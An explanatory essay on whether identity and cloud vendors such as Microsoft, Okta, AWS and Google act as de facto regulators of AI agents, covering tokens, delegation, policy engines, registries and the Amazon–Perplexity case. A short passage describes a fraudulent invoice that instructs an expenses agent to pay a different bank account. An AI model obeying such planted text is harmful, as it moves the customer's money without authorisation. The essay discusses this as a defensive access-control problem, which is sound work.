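# Identity and cloud platforms as de facto regulators of AI agent behaviour

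## How AI agents get permission to act

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions in other systems, such as reading files, sending messages or buying goods. The owners of those systems generally let in only people and programs they recognise, so an agent needs an account, a credential and the acceptance of whoever runs the system. Often it also needs a listing in a catalogue where customers can find it.

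A small number of companies supply or control much of the infrastructure that gives AI agents permission to act. These platform vendors, which include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Okta, Salesforce and Cloudflare, supply the identity, cloud, marketplace or traffic-filtering services on which agents depend. None of them has legal authority to regulate AI agents, but an agent that does not meet their conditions may be unable to do its job. This raises the question of whether they have become de facto regulators, whose rules others must follow in practice though not by law. The answer depends partly on who checks what and when.

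Suppose a manufacturing company sets up an agent to handle its expenses. The agent reads supplier invoices stored in one cloud, posts the amounts to an accounting ledger that another firm runs, and orders supplies such as printer toner from a retailer's website. The company is the customer here: the organisation that deploys the agent and configures the vendors' tools. The agent's work depends on four checkpoints:

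- an identity provider, which issues the agent's credential;
- a policy engine, which checks the agent's requests against written rules;
- a marketplace or registry, which listed the agent so that the company could find it;
- the retailer's website, which admits the agent or blocks it.

The agent needs separate permission at each checkpoint. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, consider a similar case, in which an assistant drafts a report from company records and sends it to an outside recipient. They conclude that each boundary needs its own decision, since access to a document does not necessarily include authority to transmit it. In the same way, permission to read an invoice does not let the expenses agent post it to the ledger, and the retailer does not recognise the agent's permission to use the ledger.

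### The identity provider and the access token

When a request reaches the ledger, the firm that runs it has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide what that party may do (authorisation). The *Glossary* of NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines authentication as a process in which a claimant proves control of something bound to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key.

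The ledger firm could keep its own passwords for every outside program, but companies often leave that work to an identity provider, a service that keeps the directory of accounts and issues proof of who or what is asking for access. The ledger is then a relying party, meaning it receives that proof and decides whether to accept it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, recommends this division because it lets a company manage all its agents' permissions in one place.

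The proof is usually an access token, a short-lived digital pass stating what its holder may do. Before tokens, a person who wanted one program to use another service had to give it their password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the main standard for tokens, lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can cut it off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. In the draft's example of the alternative, a personal finance service reads a customer's bank transactions without seeing their bank password.

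For the expenses agent, with the company's identity provider issuing the tokens, the standard sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks the identity provider for permission to post entries to the ledger.
2. The company's finance manager signs in to the identity provider directly and approves the request.
3. The identity provider gives the agent a temporary record of that approval.
4. The agent proves its own identity, hands over the record and receives an access token.
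5. The agent attaches the token to its request, and the ledger checks the token and records the entry.

The token has a scope, which limits the kind of access (read-only, for instance), and an expiry time, which limits the damage if somebody steals it. OAuth does not define any scopes. The operator of the service that issues the tokens usually defines them, so a customer can divide up its agent's permissions only as finely as that operator allows. Hardt and colleagues point out that the issuing service can apply its policies once, when it creates the token, and after that the relying party only has to confirm that the token is valid.

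South names Microsoft, with its Entra Agent ID product, and Okta among the vendors at this checkpoint. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Google have proposed their own approaches, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). The identity provider need not be the company whose cloud runs the agent. Microsoft, for example, offers identities to agents that customers build on AWS.

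### Acting for somebody else

The finance manager's approval in step 2 is a form of delegation, in which a person or organisation gives an agent limited authority to act for them. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* distinguishes delegated access, which uses rights that a human user chooses to pass on, from autonomous access, which uses rights that the customer assigns directly to the agent. The expenses agent might well use both, reading the invoice folder every night under its own rights and posting a payment under the manager's.

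Zhou and Zhang define four terms that people use loosely. *Authority* covers all the resources a party may access and all the effects it may produce. A *permission* is one specific allowed operation. A *grant* passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an *approval* is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive operation or a wider grant. For example, the finance manager may have authority over all office spending, grant the agent authority to order supplies up to £500, and separately approve one order for £900.

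How the customer sets up the delegation determines what the relying party can see. If the agent reuses the manager's login, the ledger will show that the manager made the payment. This is impersonation, which South describes as common and as a serious gap in accountability. The remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that the agent presents its own credential and the user's token, and the issuing service creates a new token with separate entries for the user and the agent. The ledger can then record that this agent posted the payment for that manager.

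Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed code that a program sends to a service. If several programs share a key, the service cannot use it to identify which one is calling. An expenses agent running on a shared key would therefore have no distinct identity to check.

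### How an agent differs from a service account

Companies were giving accounts to software long before AI agents. These are called service accounts, and a typical one belongs to a script that copies payroll files every night. A programmer has written each step of the script in advance, so an administrator can work out which permissions it needs and grant only those.

Microsoft's *Agent service principals* describes the company's standard service accounts as designed for "static, deterministic workloads", and its *Key concepts* recommends against using them for agents. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the alternative, but researchers and government bodies with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions about the source of the difficulty.

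The biggest difference is that an agent chooses its own steps. If told to keep the office stocked with toner, the expenses agent might reorder from the usual retailer, compare three others, or search old emails for a discount code. If an invoice arrives as a scan, the agent might read it itself or send it to an outside service, which would disclose the invoice to another company. An administrator cannot list all these possible steps beforehand. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets only the permissions its task requires. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to apply this rule to an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

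Text that an agent reads can change what it does. A fraudulent invoice might include a line telling the agent to pay a different bank account, and the agent may do so with a valid credential even though nobody at the company has authorised the payment. Otsuka and colleagues argue that every current authentication method has this limit, because a token or certificate can establish which agent is making a request but cannot guarantee what that agent will do next.

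Agents can also start or call on other agents. The expenses agent might pass a foreign invoice to a document-reading agent, which passes the text to a translation agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a coding agent that hands a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. This would require several nested tokens, which OAuth was not designed to handle efficiently. The accepted principle is that each handover should narrow the permissions. According to Otsuka and colleagues, though, no widely deployed token format records the whole chain in a form that each relying party can verify. The last system in the chain may therefore have no reliable way to trace a request back to the person who started it.

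One agent may also serve many people at once. If the finance manager and a warehouse clerk both question the expenses agent in a shared chat channel, the agent may hold information that only the manager is entitled to see. South reports that no popular protocol supports this kind of shared use, because OAuth's designers had individual users in mind.

Microsoft notes that an agent may exist for only a few minutes, and that an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Procedures designed for stable programs with known owners do not work well for such agents.

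### The policy engine

Nobody can settle every permission in advance, so customers need a way to check permissions when the agent acts. Asking a person each time is impractical. South gives the example of an agent managing an advertising budget. One instruction from an analyst could produce hundreds of operations within seconds, and the analyst would soon be approving requests without reading them.

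Most of that work moves to a policy engine, software that checks each request against written rules and allows or blocks it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a typical design, in which a gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and compares it with the customer's rules. The rules can refer to the user's identity, the details of the request, or what has already happened in the session. The company could allow ledger entries below £1,000, require a manager's approval before any order, and block further orders once the session's total reaches a budget.

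Rules that account for an agent's earlier actions matter because a series of permitted steps can produce a result nobody intended. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, identify this as a central difficulty in governing agents. For example, an agent could place ten £90 orders, each within a £100 limit, and spend a total of £900 that the finance manager would have refused to approve.

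The gateway runs outside the agent's own code, so a misleading invoice cannot rewrite the rules, even if it changes what the agent tries to do. However, the gateway can only check traffic that passes through it, so the rules will not apply if the expenses agent uses a web browser that bypasses it. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that checks on tool requests may miss other ways a tool can act, and they describe research systems that monitor web traffic and running processes to close the gap.

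AWS, one of the main vendors, fully released its policy engine in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft applies access policies to agents through Entra.

### The marketplace or registry

The company had to find its expenses agent before it could give the agent a credential or write rules for it. It may have bought the agent from a marketplace, an online store where software firms offer agents to businesses. Or it may have used an agent registry, which lists agents with their owners, abilities and addresses. Some registries are open catalogues, while others cover only the agents and tools that one organisation has approved.

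A store listing affects which agents customers find and, if a company allows only registered agents, which ones its staff can deploy. Unlike a credential, a listing never reaches the ledger, and removing an agent from the store would not by itself invalidate the agent's tokens.

Agents can consult registries too. If the expenses agent receives an invoice in Polish, it might search a registry for a translation tool and try to connect to it in the middle of the task. South points out that the tool has no existing relationship with the agent, and that the agent's user has no grounds for trusting the tool. The description in the listing may not be enough to establish that trust. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. Otsuka and colleagues note that the agent's operator writes this card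 and no third party has to vouch for it. The value of a listing therefore depends on what the registry's operator verifies.

AWS, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce sell agents through their marketplaces, Channel Dive reports. These stores have grown quickly. Microsoft's Agent Store had just over 70 agents when it opened in May 2025, according to CIO Dive, and Forrester's *Salesforce's New AgentExchange Store* counts more than 13,000 items in Salesforce's merged store, though that total includes ordinary apps and components. AWS fully released its agent registry on August 31, 2026, and Google, Microsoft and the software firm MuleSoft have similar ones, according to *What Is AWS Agent Registry?* (Winks, 2026).

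### The website

To order the toner, the agent has to go outside the systems the company has arranged for it to use. The retailer is a relying party like the ledger firm, but it may have no agreement with the company's identity provider and no reason to accept its tokens. Booth and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Their proposed NIST project begins with agents inside enterprises, where there is more control and visibility, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

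Some agents present no token and instead operate a web browser much as a person does, clicking buttons and filling in forms. South warns that these agents in effect impersonate their users and bypass the controls that depend on tokens. A retailer may find it hard to tell the expenses agent from a human shopper, or from a hostile bot copying the site's prices, so retailers that block bots aggressively will turn away some legitimate agents.

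Web Bot Auth is a proposed method for bots and agents to sign their web requests so that sites can verify the sender. The signature identifies the platform behind the agent, but it doesn't show that, for example, a finance manager agreed to buy toner, so payment needs separate evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The manager might sign one mandate for the general instruction and another for the specific basket of goods, or sign only the first and let the agent complete the purchase if it meets the conditions set there.

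Cloudflare and Vercel, which provide website security and hosting, are among the companies backing Web Bot Auth. For purchases, *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's protocol alongside Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants, and a checkout standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe.

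## What makes a platform a de facto regulator

Each of the four checkpoints can stop an agent from doing something, but that alone does not make a platform vendor a regulator, just as locking its doors at night does not make a retailer one. Deciding whether a vendor is a de facto regulator takes more precise tests.

Scholars define regulation in many ways, but they mean similar things by it. *What is regulation?* (Koop and Lodge, 2015) analysed 101 of the most-cited articles on the subject from six fields, including law, economics and political science. Every article treated regulation as something a regulator does intentionally. Among its components, 76% of the articles mentioned setting standards, 60% sanctions and 58% monitoring.

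These components supply the first three tests below. A public agency can also rely on the law to make people obey, which a private company generally cannot do, so the fourth test asks what keeps people under the company's rules. A company is a de facto regulator of agents to the extent that:

1. it sets general rules of conduct, which tell a whole class of agents, or the people who build and use them, what they may do;
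2. it monitors whether they comply;
3. it can impose a penalty that matters to them, such as suspending a credential or removing a listing;
4. those bound by the rules cannot easily leave.

Suppose an identity provider announces that agents using its credentials may not pay a new supplier until a person approves the payment. The provider checks the agents' activity records and suspends any agent that breaks the rule. Without a credential, the manufacturing company's expenses agent could not post invoices to the ledger. If switching to another provider meant setting up every account again, the company would probably obey, even though no law required it to. If it could switch in an afternoon, the rule would be only a product feature that it could avoid by changing providers.

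The tests apply to a particular rule and a particular group of people, so the same vendor might regulate the developers who sell agents in its marketplace but leave the customers of its policy engine to write their own rules.

### The theory behind the tests

*Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a 2000 essay by the legal scholar, argues that the internet's software and hardware, which it calls code, regulate behaviour by determining what people can do online. One of its main examples is identification. A driver's licence shows a police officer the holder's name, address and age, even if the officer needs only one of these. An online certificate could confirm that someone is over 18 and reveal nothing else, or it could reveal everything it holds. Whoever designs the certificate makes that choice for everyone who uses it. The designers of agent tokens face a similar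 choice, since the token's format determines whether a ledger can record both the agent and the person behind it.

Lessig's idea is broader than the four tests, because it includes limits that nobody intended as rules. For example, OAuth's poor support for agents that serve several people limits what companies can do with such agents. But nobody decided that agents should not serve groups, and nobody penalises those that do. Under the four tests, code is part of regulation only when somebody uses it to apply a rule, check compliance or impose a penalty. A policy engine can do much of this in one step when it blocks a request. One blocked request may do the customer little harm, though, so the third test also has to cover what the vendor can do next.

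Platforms can also regulate through written rules and staff. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) used interviews and internal documents to study how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube decided which posts to remove. All three companies had detailed rules, trained people to apply them, and revised them in response to governments, news coverage and outside groups. Klonick concluded that these were best understood as systems of governance. By contrast, a vendor that suspends one troublesome agent has only made a business decision. Rules can count as general without being perfectly even-handed. Klonick notes that Facebook and Twitter both had separate rules for Donald Trump's posts.

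The fourth test matters because the option to leave can reverse the balance of power. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) compares auditors with large companies that police their business partners. An auditor's main sanction is refusing to approve a client's report, but the client can then hire another auditor. A large company is usually an important customer or partner of the businesses it polices, so it can seriously harm them by ending the relationship.

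Van Loo's history of stock exchanges illustrates the same point. In the early 1900s the New York Stock Exchange had rules, but brokers could also trade in offices, in coffee houses and on the street, so the exchange handled only a fraction of trades even in New York. Federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983.

Platform vendors do not all fall on one side of this comparison. A customer pays its identity provider, as a client pays an auditor, and can threaten to switch to another. The vendor's power over that customer therefore depends on how hard it would be to switch. A developer who sells agents through a vendor's marketplace is in a weaker position because the vendor controls access to the buyers.

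A company that controls access to a market can enforce its own rules without regulatory powers. Tusikov's *Transnational non-state regulatory regimes* describes how Apple's contracts require suppliers to meet labour and environmental standards. Suppliers must demonstrate compliance in outside audits and may lose their contracts if they fail. Few are in a position to refuse, given Apple's share of the market. The arrangement meets all four tests.

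Tusikov's other work concerns "chokepoints", services such as payments, search and domain names that websites need and a few large companies supply. The book *Chokepoints* examines eight agreements under which companies such as Google and PayPal acted against websites selling counterfeit goods. A payment company can put great pressure on a shop just by declining to process its payments. An identity provider might have similar power over an agent that cannot work without the provider's credentials.

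### What de facto regulation is not

Market power is the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing much business. It often helps a company pass the fourth test, but it does not satisfy the first. A dominant cloud vendor could charge very high prices and take no interest in what its customers' agents do. Regulators might have good reason to investigate its prices, but the vendor would not be regulating agents. Market power and de facto regulation do often occur together. *Delegation Rights* (2026) draws on economic research into platforms as private governors, which use technical and contractual rules to shape how developers and merchants take part.

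Contracts are harder to separate from regulation, because most private rules take the form of contract terms. An ordinary contract records what two parties have agreed about their own dealings, and either could have asked for different terms. A vendor's standard terms start to resemble regulation when they are the same for every customer, the vendor polices them, and refusing them would shut a customer out of something it needs. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe websites' terms of service as "private regulation" for similar reasons. They point to clauses that ban bots, automated access or the sharing of login details, which a website can enforce by blocking an agent and by suing its developer.

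A security product helps customers enforce their own decisions. A manufacturing company that uses a policy engine to forbid its agents to spend more than £500 is managing its own affairs. The vendor becomes a regulator only if it adds rules that the customer did not choose and cannot switch off.

A company may also enforce public law on the state's behalf. Van Loo distinguishes three reasons companies police others: pure self-interest, a legal incentive or a legal requirement. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, used a legal requirement in a settlement that made Facebook bind its service providers by contract to "appropriate privacy protections". Similar orders or guidance have applied to banks, oil companies and drug manufacturers.

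The state can also apply pressure without passing a law. The agreements in Tusikov's study were officially voluntary, but government officials used varying degrees of coercion to secure them. Bannerman (2019), in a review of *Chokepoints*, recounts that payment companies were reluctant to cooperate in the UK until the City of London Police threatened them with money-laundering charges.

In these cases, a platform acts as a regulator to the extent that it chose the content of the rule. If a law required identity providers to record the owner of every agent, a provider that turned away unregistered agents would be enforcing that law. A provider that also decided to ban agents from giving medical advice would be making its own rule. Facebook's case was somewhere in between, because the government set the goal and left Facebook to write the contract terms. A company in that position enforces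 government policy but also has some regulatory power of its own.

### The argument in five premises

The case for calling platform vendors de facto regulators of AI agents can be set out as follows:

1. Agents cannot act in protected systems without a credential or the acceptance of whoever runs the system.
2. A few vendors supply most of these credentials and decide, or help to decide, which agents those systems accept.
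3. The vendors attach rules of conduct to what they supply, and they can enforce those rules.
4. Leaving a vendor is costly.
5. Public rules neither displace the vendors' rules nor provide for their review.

Therefore, vendors set the practical rules for AI agents.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a system that lets anyone in is not protected. However, an agent does not always need its own credential. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that work through a browser where the user has already logged in, or that use login cookies supplied by the user. These agents still depend on a credential, but vendors of agent identities do not control it. Those vendors therefore have more power inside a company, where administrators can insist on separate agent accounts, than on the open web.

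The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major developers, including cloud platforms, have made agent identity management a core product and that it is becoming shared cloud infrastructure. This supports the claim that agents will depend on large vendors. But these companies developed their products independently, so customers may have several to choose from.

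The argument can hold even with some competition. If ten vendors each had customers who could not afford to leave, each vendor could still impose rules on its own customers. Concentration mainly affects how widely a single rule applies and whether a new customer can avoid it. Premise 4, on the cost of leaving, therefore matters more than premise 2 for customers who have already committed to a vendor.

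Premise 3 claims both that a vendor can enforce rules and that it enforces rules of its own. The first claim can be true without the second, because a vendor may be able to block every request an agent makes and still have no view on which requests should go through. The premise therefore requires, besides the technical means of enforcement, rules that the vendor itself wrote and some sign that it acts on them.

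### Is the fifth premise necessary?

A company can regulate alongside the state. Apple's suppliers, for example, have to obey both national labour law and Apple's own standards. So if premises 1 to 4 are true, vendors can be de facto regulators even if premise 5 is false.

The argument's conclusion is stronger than that, though. It says that vendors set *the* practical rules, which does require the first half of premise 5. If an enforced law already required a person to approve every payment an agent makes to a new supplier, an identity provider's adoption of the same rule would change very little. Private rules have the most effect where no law applies, where they are stricter than the law, or where nobody enforces the law.

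Neither conclusion depends on the second half of the premise, about review. Courts routinely review the decisions of public regulators without making them any less regulators. Whether anyone can overturn a vendor's decision matters a great deal for accountability, but it does not determine whether the vendor regulates.

The first half of premise 5 is largely right about current law written specifically for agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has established a framework for liability when an autonomous agent causes harm, and that the United States has no federal law on AI identity. They note that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. Lessig argues that when government steps aside, private interests take its place and pursue their own ends, which is a reason not to regard such gaps as neutral.

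General law still applies, and sometimes it strengthens private rules. Tusikov points out that companies that regulate through contracts rely indirectly on the courts to enforce them. Pattison and colleagues argue that existing laws and terms of service give websites and cloud security companies almost unlimited discretion to block agents. They cite, among other cases, a preliminary court order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users.

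An appeals court has since overturned that order. The dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon argued that Perplexity's tool had accessed its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, found that Amazon was unlikely to win that claim (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). In September it left the ruling in place.

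The case shows that premise 5 is too strong. A court used a general law to limit what a large company could do about an agent it did not want. But the ruling concerned only a preliminary order under hacking law, and lifting that order against Perplexity does not oblige Amazon to let the agent in. A website can still try to block agents by technical means, and an identity provider's rules for its own customers raise different legal questions. It would be more accurate to say that few public rules deal specifically with agents, and that courts review private rules only occasionally and under laws written for other purposes.

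### Four hard cases

A small identity provider might forbid agents to make any payments, watch for violations and close the accounts of customers who break the rule. It would pass the first three tests but fail the fourth for most customers, who could simply choose another provider, as brokers once could with the New York Stock Exchange. It would therefore not be a regulator of agents in general. It might still regulate a handful of customers who have built their systems around it, since the fourth test depends on the customer's position and not on the vendor's size. The result would also change if every provider adopted the same ban, because switching would no longer help. Klonick saw a similar risk in social media, where content rules were becoming more alike across platforms.

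A dominant vendor whose customers write every rule fails the first test, even though those customers cannot easily leave and its software may monitor and block everything their agents do. This is true only if the customers have a real choice of rules. If the vendor's token service offers only the scopes "read everything" and "read nothing", no customer can write a rule for anything in between. Default settings can have a similar effect if customers rarely change them. In Lessig's terms, the vendor would be regulating by design. Under the four tests, it would be regulating only if it used those limits to impose a rule of conduct, and outsiders may find it hard to establish that intention.

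An open-source policy engine might ship with a default rule that agents cannot delete files. Thousands of companies might keep that rule without thinking about it, which would give the engine's developers real influence. But the developers do not monitor those companies and cannot punish them, and anyone can delete the rule because open-source software may be freely copied and changed. The engine therefore fails three of the four tests, even if it becomes the most popular product of its kind. An organisation that runs the same software as a service could pass them, because it would control who gets access and on what terms.

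The most difficult case is a website that blocks all agents. Pattison and colleagues report that several large sites, including Amazon, restrict automated access in their terms, and that the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with such tools. To an agent developer, a complete ban looks more like exclusion than regulation. Koop and Lodge cite earlier scholars who held that regulating an activity means controlling it while accepting that it has value, a definition that excludes simply forbidding it.

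To the shopper, however, the ban on agents is a general rule of conduct. Shoppers may still shop on the site themselves, but not through an agent, and the site can enforce this rule by closing their accounts. *Delegation Rights* describes the issue as whether users can choose how they exercise the rights attached to their own accounts. It adds that a complete ban on agents may protect a platform from a new kind of intermediary between it and its users.

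Whether the site is a regulator then depends on the fourth test. A shopper who cannot use an agent at one toner retailer can go to another, but someone whose messages, contacts or customers are all on one platform may have nowhere else to go. The test also becomes easier to pass when many sites use the same filter. Cloudflare offers its agent-blocking tool, Turnstile, free to any site. If thousands of sites accepted a filtering company's own judgement about which agents to admit, that company could have far more influence over agents than any single site.

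### Does the word "regulator" claim too much?

Some people will object that calling platforms regulators makes ordinary product design sound like government. A calendar program that allows 50 guests per meeting restricts everyone who uses it, but its designers may only have wanted to stop it from crashing. If that limit counts as regulation, almost every product regulates its users. The word "regulator" also suggests a public purpose, consultation and a right of appeal, none of which a vendor necessarily offers.

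Academic usage partly supports the objection. Koop and Lodge found that the typical regulator in the literature is a public body that sets binding standards for private businesses, and only 35% of the articles mentioned private regulators. Klonick, who describes platforms as governors, says in a footnote that she uses "regulate" in a more colloquial sense than scholars who reserve it for government action.

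However, the four tests already exclude the calendar, because its guest limit restricts capacity and nobody monitors users or penalises them for trying to exceed it. Academic usage does not rule out private regulators either, since the other 65% of the articles neither included nor excluded them. Koop and Lodge suggest thinking of regulation as a category with a typical case at its centre and less typical ones around it. A vendor that sets, monitors and enforces rules of conduct has most of the features of the typical case, and calling it a "de facto" regulator makes clear that it lacks legal authority.

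A vendor can be a de facto regulator even if its motive is commercial. Van Loo gives the example of a bank that inspects land it holds as security for a loan, to check that the borrower is not releasing hazardous chemicals there. The bank is protecting its money, but its inspections may still change how the borrower behaves.

The objection is more persuasive for rules that mainly protect the vendor's own systems. A vendor may limit how many requests an agent can send each minute and suspend agents that exceed the limit. The main purpose of such a limit may be to keep the service running, and it does not restrict what the agent uses its requests for. A rule against paying unapproved suppliers, however, governs the agent's conduct towards other people, in systems that the vendor may not own. The case for calling a vendor a regulator is much stronger when its rules are of this second kind, though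 whether those rules are legitimate is a separate question.

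## Issuing and withdrawing an agent's identity

An identity provider can issue an agent an identity and later withdraw it. Whether this makes the provider a regulator depends on who decides to issue or withdraw the identity, and on how much access the agent keeps after a withdrawal.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which became generally available on May 1, 2026, extends the directory in which companies already keep their employees' accounts.

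### Creating an identity in Entra

Every agent identity in Entra comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) explains that the agent identity has no credentials of its own and relies on the blueprint to prove to Entra that its requests are genuine. An agent can also have a user account if it has to use services designed for people, such as email.

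For the manufacturing company's expenses agent, the process might go as follows:

1. An engineer creates a blueprint for expenses agents.
2. The engineer names the finance manager as the blueprint's sponsor, the person who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it.
3. The engineer uses the blueprint to create an identity for the agent, again with the finance manager as sponsor.
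4. An administrator gives that identity permission to read the invoice folder.

The company can let any employee create blueprints or reserve the task for two administrative roles, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new blueprint and agent identity. An owner, who looks after the technical settings, is optional. If an employee creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor. The sponsor can also be a group, and every member can then disable the agent. Group sponsorship helps when people leave the company, but the agent may then have no single person responsible for it.

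Sometimes the platform creates the identity without anyone at the company deciding to. Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, creates the blueprint and the identity automatically. According to EntraDiff, Microsoft also began moving older agents built in Copilot Studio, another of its agent-building tools, to agent identities in September 2026, without waiting for customers to do it.

### Tokens, logs and the off switch

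The agent obtains a token in two steps. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes these steps for agents acting under their own rights. First, the blueprint proves its identity to Entra and names the agent that needs access, and Entra returns an intermediate token. The agent then exchanges this for an access token that works at only one service, such as the invoice store. When the agent acts for the finance manager, it receives an on-behalf-of token.

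Entra's tokens contain extra entries that show whether the caller is an agent and who it is acting for. Microsoft advises relying parties to check these entries as well as the usual ones, such as the issuer and the expiry time. A relying party that checks only the usual entries could accept a valid token without noticing that it came from an agent.

Microsoft's logs have a similar weakness. Entra records the creation of an agent identity as "Add service principal", the same event it records for ordinary software, though administrators can pick out the agents using a field called agentType. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, do not separate agents from other applications. Microsoft says investigators have to match those logs against the sign-in records to identify the agents.

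To withdraw an identity, an administrator can disable one agent or a whole blueprint. Either step stops those agents from obtaining new tokens but keeps their records for an investigation, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. A sponsor can also disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on. Microsoft is also testing an optional policy for inactive agents. It warns the owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, EntraDiff reports.

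If the manufacturing company bought its agent from a software firm, that firm may use the same blueprint for many customers. Disabling the blueprint everywhere can make all those customers' agents fail. The software firm may therefore be able to shut down the agent without the manufacturing company's consent.

### Who makes each decision

The table shows who would make the main decisions about the expenses agent if the ledger firm accepted Entra's tokens.

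| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The agent must have a sponsor | Microsoft, the vendor |
| The finance manager will be the sponsor | The manufacturing company, the customer |
| The agent may read the invoice folder | The customer |
| The agent may not hold certain powerful administrative roles | The vendor |
| An ordinary token lasts 60 to 90 minutes | The vendor, by default |
| The ledger accepts tokens from Entra | The ledger firm, the relying party |
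| The agent may add ledger entries but not delete them | The relying party defines the permissions, and the customer chooses among them |
| The agent's identity should end | The customer, or the software firm that controls the blueprint |
| The ledger rechecks a token after the customer disables the agent | The relying party, if the vendor gives it a way to do so |

The customer makes most of the decisions about what this agent does. Microsoft's own rules mainly concern who is responsible for an agent and how much power it can have over the directory. These rules are general, and Entra can enforce them by refusing to create an identity or assign a role. They therefore nearly pass the first three tests for a de facto regulator, although registration rules set few requirements for how an agent should behave once it is running.

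They do less well on the fourth test, because a customer that finds the rules for agents inconvenient can register its agent as an ordinary application instead. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities might push teams to do this, which would make agents harder to tell apart from other software. The customer would still depend on Entra but would escape the rules that Entra applies only to agents.

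### How the other vendors differ

The sponsor requirement is Microsoft's choice, since its competitors do not require one. Okta's *Add AI agents manually* recommends at least two owners for each agent but makes them optional. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* lists the details that Amazon's directory holds about each agent, such as its name, OAuth return addresses and creation time, but the list does not include a responsible person.

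AWS concentrates more on protecting the credentials agents use elsewhere. Its directory covers agents on Amazon's cloud and on customers' own machines, and includes a "token vault" for OAuth tokens and API keys. The vault releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that obtained it. If the finance manager has authorised the expenses agent to use the ledger, a warehouse clerk using the same agent should not be able to use that authorisation. AWS also supports impersonation, in which the service an agent contacts bases its decision on whatever credentials the agent presents.

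Google ties an agent's identity to the cloud resource that hosts it, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*. Google issues the agent a 24-hour certificate and renews it automatically. Access tokens for Google's services work only with this certificate, so a thief cannot use a copied token from another machine. When an agent acts for a user, Google's logs show both identities.

An agent's identity is tied to the host, so if the company deletes its expenses agent and installs an identical copy, the copy gets a new identity and none of the old permissions. The old permissions stay in the company's policies as inactive entries until somebody removes them.

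Okta sells identity as a separate service and does not run a large cloud of its own. According to Okta's *AI agents*, a newly registered agent is "staged" until somebody activates it, and an administrator can later deactivate or delete it. Okta also links the agent to an application through which people sign in to use the agent.

### Access across company boundaries

It is harder to establish who vouches for an agent when another firm holds the record of its access. Applications that share a user's data normally connect directly through OAuth. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that the user's identity provider cannot see this connection, even if it signs the user in to both applications.

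Cross App Access changes this by putting the identity provider between the two applications. SecurityBrief UK reports that Okta has built the method into a generally available product called Agent SSO. The underlying technical specification is still a draft, and its authors include employees of Okta and its competitor Ping Identity.

Suppose the manufacturing company uses Okta to sign its staff in to both the expenses application and the ledger. The agent would then get access as follows:

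1. The finance manager signs in to the expenses application, and Okta issues an identity assertion, a signed statement of who the manager is.
2. The agent sends the assertion to Okta and asks for access to the ledger.
3. Okta checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, Okta issues a signed grant addressed to the ledger firm, which identifies the manager and the agent and may list the permissions requested.
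4. The agent takes the grant to the ledger firm's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens for the ledger.
5. The authorisation server decides whether to honour the grant and which permissions to allow, and then issues an access token.
6. The agent uses the token to post the invoice.

Okta vouches for the manager's identity and for the company's decision to allow the connection, and it can refuse at step 3. The ledger firm can refuse at step 5, or accept the grant but allow the agent to do less than it requested. The manager does not have to approve anything at the ledger, because the company's administrators have already set the policy.

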